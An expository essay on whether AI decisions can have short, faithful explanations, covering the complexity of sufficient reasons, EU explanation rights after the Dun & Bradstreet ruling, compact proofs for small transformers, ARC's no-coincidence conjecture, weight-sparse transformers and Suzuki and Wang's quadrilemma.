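The answers along the path that an applicant's data followed through a decision tree always give one sufficient reason for the decision, without any search. Some of those answers may be unnecessary, though, and finding a shortest reason can mean searching through many sets of features. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten features from a hundred. Checking any one set is quick, because the computer only has to see whether all the paths consistent with the applicant's values for those features lead to the same decision.

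With a neural network, even checking whether a reason is sufficient is hard. One applicant who shares the named features but gets the opposite decision proves that it is not. If no such applicant exists, a computer checking a two-feature reason by brute force would have to test all 2^98 combinations of the other 98 features. Finding a shortest reason requires this check as well as a search through possible sets of features, which is why the problem falls in Σ₂ᵖ.

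Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, describe a less ambitious method. It starts with all the features and tries dropping each in turn, keeping a feature only if the remaining ones would not be sufficient without it. For a hundred features this takes a hundred checks. The resulting explanation has no unnecessary features, but it may be far from the shortest. Suppose an applicant to the points-score lender has both main features and 90 small ones. If the method tries the small features first, it ends with the two main ones. If it tries the 30-point feature first, it drops that feature, because the applicant would still have 62.5 points, and ends with 81 features.

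A decision can also have a huge number of reasons that contain nothing unnecessary. Bassan and colleagues prove that this number can grow almost as fast as 2^n for n features. If a lender approves anyone with at least 50 of 100 features, an applicant who has all 100 has about 10^29 shortest reasons, each naming a different set of 50. Brcic and Yampolskiy worried that whoever writes an explanation could choose the most flattering one, and here the lender could do that without saying anything false.

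Bassan and colleagues also study global sufficient reasons, where the same set of features has to settle the decision for every applicant. If a system's decisions vary, it has only one such set without unnecessary members, made up of the features that affect at least one decision. Finding this set is in P for decision trees and coNP-complete for neural networks, which makes it easier than finding a shortest reason for one decision. For linear models it is harder, since the global problem is coNP-complete and the local one is in P. Despite its name, a global sufficient reason doesn't explain the whole system. In the points score, it contains all hundred features but not what each is worth.

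Many applicants would find it more useful to know what would have to change. A rejected applicant with the 40-point feature and 79 small ones has a shortest sufficient reason of 20 features, but one more small feature would bring them to 60 points and approval. Finding the fewest changes is NP-complete for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues also prove that, if the weights have limited precision and a further assumption about complexity classes holds, the problem is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. But to test whether a single yes-or-no feature, such as the applicant's sex, made the difference by itself, it is enough to run the network again with that feature changed.

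Some networks have a structure that makes the search easier. A neural additive model, for example, passes each feature through its own small network and adds up the results. Once the computer knows the lowest and highest values each small network can produce, it can rank the features as it does for a linear model. Finding those values can still be hard. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) treats part of the task as a reachability problem, which means determining whether inputs in a given range can produce outputs in a given range.

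All these classifications describe the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, so a particular network may be much easier to explain. But finding an explanation can still take a lot of computing time in practice. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) reports a search for sufficient reasons in networks whose simplified neurons either fire or stay silent. The first method, which translated the problem into logic and used a general-purpose solver, took hours, so the researchers also tried a version based on integer arithmetic.

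### Reasons that hold for most applicants

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports that sufficient reasons are often criticized as too strict and therefore too long. Researchers have responded with probabilistic reasons, which only have to preserve the decision with some minimum probability when the other features vary at random.

In the points score, a strict reason for rejecting an applicant who has the 40-point feature but not the 30-point one must include 20 features. Suppose each small feature is equally likely to be present or absent. Then only about one in 12 billion applicants with that combination of main features would have enough small features to be approved, so the combination explains the rejection almost perfectly. But if each applicant had a 90% chance of having each small feature, the lender would approve most applicants with the same combination.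 The reliability of a probabilistic reason therefore depends on how good the lender's information is about who applies.

Allowing exceptions can shorten the reason but make it harder to find. Adding another of the applicant's features to a sufficient set can make it insufficient when reasons are probabilistic, but never when they are strict. Suppose the lender approved an applicant because they had the 40-point feature and 80 small ones. If the other features are coin flips, the 40-point feature alone gives about a 50% chance of approval, because half of such applicants also have the 30-point feature. Adding the fact that this applicant lacks the 30-point feature cuts the chance to one in 12 billion.

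A method that drops one feature at a time can therefore stop too early. As Bassan, Huang and Katz explain, even finding a probabilistic reason from which no feature can be removed is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for decision trees, although the same task for strict reasons takes only polynomial time. They also prove that no efficient method can guarantee a result within any bounded factor of the shortest probabilistic reason for a single decision, even under very simple assumptions. The corresponding global problem is easier. If a fixed set of data represents the applicants, efficient methods can come within a constant factor of the shortest set of features, even for neural networks.

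Calculating the exact probability requires a count that is #P-complete to compute, even for a linear model. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently approximate this count for linear models but, under standard assumptions, not for neural networks.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). In that case, a phone company refused a customer, CK, a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough.

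Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data, and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this was not enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency gave her nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, declined to act. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to provide.

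The expert considered the minimum explanation to be the personal data used, the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. For a points score, this comes close to a faithful explanation of the whole system and might fill a few pages. For a large neural network, the formula would include every weight, and Yampolskiy is right that such an explanation is useless.

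The CJEU did not go that far. Paragraph 66 of the ruling, as quoted by the German data protection site datenschutz notizen, lets a person require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain a specific result. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* summarizes this as explaining the procedure and principles instead of disclosing the algorithm.

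Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right against the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system to make a decision. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, if the decision has legal effects or affects a person in a similarly significant way, that person can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

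It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. The AI Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rest of the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, apart from provisions with their own dates. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also warns against assuming that the Omnibus extended every deadline. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

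### Does the law demand the impossible?

Rao proves in Theorem 4.6 that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. The proof rests on the assumptions that unrestricted systems can have any description length and that people can understand explanations only up to some limit. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, there are then some systems for which any explanation within that limit is wrong somewhere.

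Like the gap theorem, the proof leaves open how often the explanation must be wrong, and a regulator might well consider one wrong answer in 2^100 negligible. For a numerical score, Rao's lower bound on the error is the smallest difference between the system's output and any other possible output. That difference can be arbitrarily close to zero, so the bound doesn't rule out an explanation with negligible error.

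The counting argument from the section on yes-or-no functions supports a similar conclusion more securely. If regulators allow every possible system, they cannot guarantee a readable and nearly faithful explanation of each one. They can make that guarantee if they allow only points-based scores with a limited number of features, or other systems with short descriptions. The theorem doesn't show whether this restriction makes credit decisions less accurate, because that depends on the data.

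Neither the CJEU's ruling nor Article 86 requires the kind of explanation the theorem rules out, a text from which a person could recover the system's answers for all other applicants. Under the ruling, CK could ask how the agency used her data to reach her score, and Article 86 concerns the main elements of one decision. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. Rao suspects a conflict there, but interpreting one output doesn't require predicting all the others. A right to an explanation of one decision also fits Rao's proposal for requirements tailored to a purpose, each with its own range of inputs, tolerated error and maximum length. Rao recognises that an auditor may need a different explanation from the person affected.

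These laws can still be hard to satisfy. The phrase "actually applied" rules out an explanation that merely sounds plausible, but neither law defines how complete an explanation must be. For the applicant who needed 81 features, a lender might name the 40-point feature as the main element. That explanation would be true and easy to read. But a neighbour with the same feature could have been rejected, and the explanation would not account for the difference.

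CK would also have needed a way to check what the agency told her. The expert proposed giving her a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, all calculated by the same rule. Such a list could show that a supposedly sufficient reason was false if it contained someone with the same named features and a different result. It could not prove a reason correct, because it covers only people the agency scored. It might also reveal other people's personal data or the agency's trade secrets. Where trade secrets prevent disclosure, Helbing's summary refers to proceedings in private, so a judge or an official, rather than the applicant, may check the explanation.

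## Small and sparse transformers: explanations that can be checked

CK could not independently check what Dun & Bradstreet told her against its scoring system. Researchers who have all of a network's weights can check an explanation against the network itself. For some very small networks, they have turned an explanation of how the network works into a mathematical proof of how often it gives the right answer.

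Most of these networks are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or numbers, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Its attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it, then adds up information from them in proportion to those weights. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers of neurons that process each token separately. Finally, the network scores every possible next token and outputs the one with the highest score.

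### Proving that a network finds the largest number

For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. On average, the networks answer correctly on 99.92% of the 64^4 (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

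Anyone can prove a network's exact accuracy by running it on every input, but this takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs that guarantee a minimum accuracy. Each proof has two parts. One is a general theorem that a certain calculation on a network's weights never overstates its accuracy. The other is a record of that calculation for a particular network. The record is nearly the whole proof, so they measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies, with average results like these:

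| Strategy | Operations (rounded) | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also bound parts of the network separately | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| The same, without allowing for what the parts share | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The second strategy makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks themselves are equally accurate in every row. A guarantee of 70% means only that the proof doesn't establish whether the network is right on the other 30% of inputs.

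### Why understanding the mechanism shortens the proof

Gross and colleagues found a simple mechanism in the trained networks. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, regardless of their positions in the input. It then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. If the input is 12, 50, 7 and 31, practically all the weight goes to 50. Near ties are harder because the weight is more spread out. If the input is 50, 49, 49 and 49, the largest number gets only about 53% of the weight.

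Knowing this structure lets a single check cover many inputs. Because the head takes a weighted average, an input with four different numbers behaves like a blend of simpler ones. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network is right on all the simpler inputs, it is also right on the original. For (10, 20, 50, 30), the simpler inputs include (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30). They keep the largest number, and also the last one because the network gives its answer at the last position. The order of the other numbers has little effect on the network, so the proof can assume the worst order without weakening the result much.

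The shorter proofs bound different parts of the network separately, which can make the bounds very loose. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0. But the first part can be as low as 0 and the second as low as −10, so bounding them separately proves only that the sum is at least −10. Moving the shared term from one part to the other before bounding them gives the correct bound of 0. Gross and colleagues knew from the mechanism which parts of the network vary with which tokens, and an adjustment of this kind raised the guarantee from 35% to 70%.

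They also estimate how many unexplained numbers each strategy leaves to be filled in by measurement. Trying every input leaves about 2^30, since there are 64 scores for each of the 2^24 inputs. The shorter proofs in the table leave between 2^13 and 2^14. Someone who understands the mechanism can rule out most possible sets of scores before starting the calculation, much as knowing that a function is monotone rules out most functions.

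### Structureless noise

The shorter proofs guarantee less because the networks follow the mechanism only approximately. The attention weights come from multiplying four matrices of learned numbers. In the product, the pattern "larger numbers get more weight" is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern, so a summary that keeps only the main pattern is almost exact. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof further by summarising each matrix first and skipping the full multiplication. They then had to assume that the small parts left out of the four summaries combine in the worst possible way. Their error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

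They call these leftovers structureless noise. To see why it is a problem, suppose 1,000 small errors, each +1 or −1, add up to the error in a score. If the signs are random, the total is usually within about 60 of zero. But someone who knows only the size of each error can prove only that the total is within 1,000 of zero. To prove a tighter bound, they have to look at the signs, and if the signs follow no pattern, no record of them is much shorter than 1,000 bits.

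These errors are where a counting limit would appear inside a real trained network. If they have as little pattern as nearly all long lists do, and they affect the network's answers, a faithful explanation has to account for them in full. A short explanation can still be faithful if the errors never change an answer, though they make the proof longer.

By a rough calculation, the noise could make the shortest faithful explanation of even one of these tiny networks nearly as long as the network itself. "It gives the largest number" is right on 99.92% of inputs for an average network, but wrong on about 13,400. If those exceptions followed no pattern, listing them along with the network's answers would take about 240,000 bits, compared with about 266,000 bits for the network's weights at 32 bits each. Some of the exceptions probably do follow a pattern, because the copying is unreliable for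 numbers up to about 6, which matters when all four numbers are that small.

Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. Chaitin's theorem would make it hard to prove that the noise in a particular network has no pattern. But they ran into the problem without such a proof, because a pattern nobody has found can't help shorten a proof about the network.

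### Proofs for other small networks

Modular addition is like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11. Earlier researchers had found that some transformers do modular addition by turning each number into an angle and averaging the two positions on a circle. The average points in the direction of half the sum, so the network still has to double the angle. Its MLP does this, but nobody had explained how.

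Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one from each neuron. In the network they studied most closely, the approximation was off by 3% to 5%. The best bounds they could prove on this error without trying all the inputs were 48% to 70%, where 100% would be worthless. Some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, and these errors partly cancel, but Yip and colleagues had no quick way to prove by how much. In 100 of the 151 networks they trained, every neuron fitted the expected pattern of frequencies, and where the approximation was good, the typical bound was about 40%.

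Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to compare rival explanations. Their main networks take two reorderings of five objects and output the result of doing one after the other. Two earlier teams had explained such networks differently. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, then wrote a verifier, a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. With their explanation, the verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, in a third of the time it takes to try every input. With the earlier explanations alone, they could not get a useful guarantee faster than by trying every input.

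A verifier of this kind must never overstate the model's accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. This addresses part of Brcic and Yampolskiy's worry about flattering explanations, because a false explanation can weaken the guarantee but not make it false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats this as a general way to grade explanations, where a tight bound indicates that an explanation is accurate and a short calculation indicates that it is simple.

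Researchers had to write all these proofs by hand for each kind of network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that learns to describe a network's activity across many layers with one shared list of features. The proof tracks the error in that description from layer to layer. If the description is off by at most ε at one layer, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to K, the error there is at most Kε plus any new error. If K is 10 at each of four layers, an error of 0.01 could grow to 100.

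Bounds obtained this way were too loose to guarantee anything about a whole language model with 33 million weights, though they gave meaningful guarantees within a single MLP layer. Much of the new error at each layer arises because several features affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a neuron. Training the crosscoder to avoid this overlap raised the share to 80%, but made its description of the network's activity about 20% less accurate.

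### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem might seem to rule out proofs of this kind. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 dissertation that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

For example, no checker can always determine whether a program ever prints "approved". If one could, we could use it to determine whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible. We would write a new program that runs the given one with its output hidden and then prints "approved". The new program would print the word exactly when the given one finishes.

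Like the counting argument, Rice's theorem is about a class, in this case all programs. It doesn't rule out a proof about one program, or a checker that is sometimes too pessimistic, such as Wu and colleagues' verifier. If the class contains only networks with finitely many possible inputs and a fixed number of steps for each, a checker can always get the answer by trying every input.

That method can take too long. A language model that reads 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs. A claim about all of them can be true even if no one has a practical way to check it.

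### The no-coincidence conjecture

Checking that a network is always right is coNP-hard, as is checking a sufficient reason. Most researchers doubt that such claims always have short proofs. A weaker kind of evidence might still exist whenever the network's behaviour would be an extraordinary coincidence if there were no reason for it.

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks and funded the work by Gross and colleagues, turned this idea into a formal conjecture. ARC's paper, *A computational no-coincidence principle*, was inspired by the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output.

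Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

- for every circuit with property P, some advice string makes V accept, and its length is polynomial in the size of the circuit;
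- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

Property P is very unlikely to hold by chance. If n is 10, then 2^20 inputs end in ten zeros, and each has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. The expected number of such cases is therefore about 1,024. If the circuit behaved like a random rearrangement of its inputs, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 10^445. Yet a circuit that flips every bit has the property, for the simple reason that it turns the final zeros into ones. The conjecture implies that every circuit with property P has some feature that the advice can describe, and that most random circuits have no such feature.

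V's acceptance is evidence that a circuit has property P, but not proof, since V may also accept some circuits that lack it. If the second condition covered all circuits without the property instead of 99% of random ones, the conjecture would amount to NP = coNP, which most researchers think is false.

Jacob Hilton, discussing the conjecture, has related the idea to counting. Ten bits can specify 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten should turn out true by chance, so only coincidences well beyond that number need an explanation.

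Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics cannot prove it, because they could never rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. Eric Neyman of ARC reports experiments in which small circuits with the property had a very obvious structure. He also notes that a refutation could show that every possible V misses some circuit with the property, without identifying the circuit. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that, under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself. ARC has since turned to a more concrete goal, which *Competing with sampling* describes as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

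Even if the conjecture is true, people may not be able to read the explanations. ARC expects the advice to be roughly as long as the circuit, which for a network with billions of weights is far longer than any book. ARC isn't looking for explanations that people can understand, because it thinks it isn't safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. The advice also explains only why a circuit has one property, so it may not be enough to recover all the circuit's outputs.

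### Training a network with few connections

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, almost all the weights are nonzero. Some of the connections are thought to be interference, meaning they do nothing useful or do slight harm. They look much like the structureless noise that hindered short proofs. Instead of describing this noise, engineers can try to train networks that have less room for it.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They usually lowered the share of nonzero weights gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in their sparsest networks. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the main advantage of weight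 sparsity is certainty that there are few interactions and no interference weights.

To measure whether this helped, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it, where a circuit is a set of nodes, such as individual neurons, and the nonzero weights that connect them. They chose which nodes to keep with an optimisation method that balances the circuit's size against its error on the task, and they fixed every other node at its average activity over the training data.

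At the same task error, the circuits in a sparse network were on average about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network that predicted the training data equally well. When Gao and colleagues instead removed the circuit and kept the rest of the network, performance on the task fell sharply.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP becomes active for either kind of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
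2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to give weight to the position of the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where it raises the score of the matching mark.

Another circuit tracks how deeply lists are nested, which the network uses to determine how many brackets to close. The circuit finds the opening brackets and averages their signal over the whole text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network close too few brackets. The network made this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability. Correctly predicting a previously unseen mistake is stronger evidence for the explanation than only fitting the cases it was based on.

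These are the best cases, because Gao and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple. They spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Circuits for harder tasks contain nodes that also serve other functions. Even the four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine. The explanation covers one task, so it falls far short of explaining the whole system.

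### Do the small circuits show what the network does?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with transformers trained on simple stories. Sparse networks again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked understandable. But further tests showed that a circuit can do well on a task without reflecting how the full network does it.

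Drori tested the method on a nonsense task in which the circuit had to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when", instead of "he" and "she". The method still found a circuit that was more than 95% accurate, using about 30 nodes compared with about ten for the sensible task. The network is unlikely to have learned the nonsense rule, so the method had in effect assembled the circuit itself by choosing which nodes to remove.

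A second test used prompts of the form "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the network should choose "him" to match the first name. In all the prompts Drori used to find the circuits, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both people were of the same sex, the full network was right 81% of the time, so it must have been doing more than choosing the opposite of the second name. Many of the circuits were wrong almost every time on these prompts.

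Part of the problem is that the network rescales its activity before producing the final scores, which amplifies the remaining signal when few nodes are left. When Drori prevented this amplification, circuits became much larger but not always more faithful. Drori also set removed nodes to zero instead of their average activity because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful. The results count against the method of finding circuits, as Drori points out, and leave open whether sparse training itself makes networks easier to understand.

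A proof would not have this weakness. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as setting every unexplained part of a network to the value that harms its performance most, so those parts can't happen to cancel out. Nobody seems to have given such a proof for a sparse language model.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for the meaning of single weights instead of choosing a circuit for each task. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers seem to be individually explainable, far more than in dense ones. This is closer to an explanation of the whole system, but it would be long. If each of a million nonzero weights needed a sentence of 100 characters, the sentences would fill a hundred thick books, and the reader would still have to work out how the weights act together.

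### The price of sparsity

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense networks of the same ability. This supports Yampolskiy's reply that systems limited to explainable decisions would perform worse, at least for this restriction and a fixed amount of computing. Better engineering could reduce the computing needed, but Gao and colleagues doubt that such networks will ever be as efficient as dense ones. They also found it hard to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

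Sparsity may not make the whole network shorter to describe. For a sparse transformer with a billion weights, a million of them nonzero, recording which weights are nonzero takes about 11 million bits, and recording their values at 16 bits each takes another 16 million. A dense network of the same size would take 16 billion bits, but it would also be far more capable. If the compute needed to run a network is proportional to its total number of weights, then by Gao and colleagues' estimate a dense network of equal ability would have only one to ten million weights, which take 16 million to 160 million bits. On these rough figures, the sparse network's description could be from nearly twice as long to about a sixth as long as the dense network's. The clearer gain is that each task uses a smaller part of the network.

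Gao and colleagues also tried to avoid most of the computation by training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. They call these results preliminary, and suggest using the method on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, rather than everything a large model does. They acknowledge that more capable models might do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. Their experiments on small networks and simple tasks can't rule this out.

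## Large language models: does good performance in a complex world force long explanations?

Experiments on small transformers can't settle whether large language models have short explanations that nobody has found yet. The counting argument can't settle this either, because a class in which most systems lack short explanations may still contain one that has a short explanation and works just as well. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) try to rule out this possibility by arguing that every system that performs well in a sufficiently complex environment needs a long explanation.

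### Four conditions that cannot all hold

Suzuki and Wang call their result a quadrilemma, because it rules out having four things at once:

- an environment with complex correct outputs
- a system that performs well in it
- an explanation that people can understand
- complete faithfulness of that explanation to the system's behaviour

In their definition, an AI system is any program that takes an input x and returns an output y, possibly using random numbers. This includes chatbots and image generators. The system's behaviour is the set of probabilities Q(y|x) that it returns y when given x. An explanation is completely faithful if an interpreter fixed in advance can calculate these probabilities from it to any desired precision. This extends the earlier definition of faithfulness to systems that can give different outputs for the same input.

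Suzuki and Wang measure performance by log loss, log₂(1/Q(y|x)), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives the correct output y for the input x. A system that is certain to give the correct output has a log loss of 0 bits, and one that gives it once in 1,024 attempts has a log loss of 10 bits. They measure complexity by C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces y from x. Like Yampolskiy, they need only the premise that people can't understand an extremely long text, and they don't define what makes an explanation understandable.

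Their Theorem 1 connects these quantities. If e is a faithful explanation of what the system does on input x, and |e| is its length in bits, then:

log₂(1/Q(y|x)) + |e| + 2 log₂(|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) − c

The constant c depends on the interpreter but not on the system, the input or the output. The third term is only about 40 bits for an explanation of a million bits. So apart from the constant, the log loss plus the length of the explanation must be at least the description length of the correct output. A lower log loss therefore raises the minimum length of the explanation. The same holds for averages over any mixture of inputs and correct outputs.

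### Why the inequality holds

The proof uses the explanation as the first part of a compressed message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the input x, and the sender wants to transmit the correct output y:

1. The sender transmits the explanation, and the receiver's interpreter calculates the probability of every possible output from it.
2. The sender transmits a code word for y, using a code that gives likelier outputs shorter code words.
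3. The receiver works out the same code from the same probabilities and looks up y.

For example, if a system has four possible outputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the code words can be 0, 10, 110 and 111. Each code word is log₂(1/Q) bits long, and none is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. Suzuki and Wang use a standard code that works for any probabilities and adds at most four bits.

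The explanation and the code word, together with a fixed decoding program, therefore form a program that produces y from x. It can't be shorter than C(y|x), the length of the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and the constant accounts for the interpreter and the decoder.

This result is stronger than the one from counting all systems, because it applies to every system that does the job well, including the simplest. It also makes precise a premise that Yampolskiy needed when he replied that explainable systems would make worse decisions: that good decisions are incompressible. The inequality doesn't establish that good decisions in real environments are incompressible.

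### Complexity that no system can predict

Some complex environments don't force long explanations. Suppose the correct output for every input is a record of 1,000 fair coin flips. Nearly every such record takes about 1,000 bits to describe, so the environment is complex by Suzuki and Wang's measure. The best possible system gives every record the same probability, and one sentence explains it faithfully. The inequality still holds because the system's log loss is 1,000 bits. Measured by log loss, the system performs poorly, although no other system could do better.

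A description of the environment's probabilities is always a faithful explanation of the best possible system. So an environment can force a long explanation only if that description is long, and even then it may not. In an appendix, Suzuki and Wang take a simple environment and slightly change the probabilities of two outputs, one of which has a very long description. An exact description of the environment is then very long too, but a system with a short explanation still performs almost perfectly.

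Proposition 7 addresses the objection that the log loss might always absorb the complexity. Its proof uses an environment with one input and one correct output, a long incompressible string. A system that always gives this output has no log loss, so its explanation has to be about as long as the string. This proves that good performance can force a long explanation, but it covers only a world with a single input.

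Even in a complex world, the explanation of an answer doesn't have to be much longer than the answer, because a program can contain a copy of its output, so the output's description length is at most about its own length. Suppose a chatbot that uses no random numbers replies with 3,000 characters of text. We can faithfully explain what it does on that input in about a page, by writing "On this input it gives the following reply" and then copying the reply. The theorem doesn't require a longer explanation, though this one may be useless to someone who wants to know why the chatbot gave that reply.

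For pictures the limit is higher. An uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes about 25 million bits, as much as the text of three thick books. But many different pictures would satisfy a request for a cat on a sofa. A good image generator spreads its probability over them, so its log loss on any particular picture is large, as it was for the coin flips.

Suzuki and Wang note that an explanation of a whole system must be at least about as long as the longest explanation for any one input. This bound alone requires only a text about as long as the system's longest answer.

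### A model that stores a million facts

Treating a long list of questions as a single input gives a much stronger bound on whole-system explanations. The calculation below is new and doesn't come from Suzuki and Wang's paper.

Suppose a system answers each question on the list separately. The probability of getting every answer right is the product of the individual probabilities, so the log losses add. A faithful explanation of the system also explains how it answers the whole list, because a short fixed program can apply the explanation to each question in turn. So the length of the explanation plus the total log loss is at least the description length of the full list of answers, apart from small terms.

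Now suppose there are a million questions, each with 2^20 (about a million) possible answers, and the correct answers follow no pattern. Each answer is a 20-bit fact, so nearly all such lists of answers have a description length of about 20 million bits. The minimum length of the explanation then depends on how much probability the system gives to the correct answers:

| Probability of each correct answer | Total log loss | Minimum length of explanation |
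|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | about 20 million bits |
| 90% | about 150,000 bits | about 19.8 million bits |
| 50% | 1 million bits | about 19 million bits |
| 1% | about 6.6 million bits | about 13.4 million bits |
| A blind guess | 20 million bits | almost nothing |

A system that always answers correctly needs an explanation of about 20 million bits, or about 800 pages of text. This is true for any architecture or training method, because the bound applies to anything that answers the questions correctly.

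Suzuki and Wang's Appendix A considers how well people could read or memorise a text of that length. At a typical reading speed of 238 words per minute, reading 800 pages would take a little under 40 hours. Memorising them would be much harder, since the record for reciting π is 70,000 digits, which is at most 233,000 bits, or little more than 1% of the list of facts.

The appendix also gives the example of a small language model with seven billion weights, which takes up 28 billion bits even when each weight is rounded to four bits. Reading that much would take about seven years without sleep, which is a good reason not to count the weights as an understandable explanation. But a shorter explanation may exist, as it does for the network that always answers "no". Whether one does depends on how much of the stored information is patternless and affects the answers.

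### A reader who already has the facts

The 800 pages are necessary only for an interpreter that lacks the facts. If the interpreter contains a database with all one million answers, "it answers with the recorded fact" is a faithful explanation of a system that is always right.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the constant c grows with the interpreter. In Suzuki and Wang's proof, c includes three times the length of the program that carries out the interpretation. An interpreter containing 20 million bits of facts makes c so large that the inequality no longer constrains the explanation. The theorem therefore limits explanations only for interpreters that are small compared with what the system has learned.

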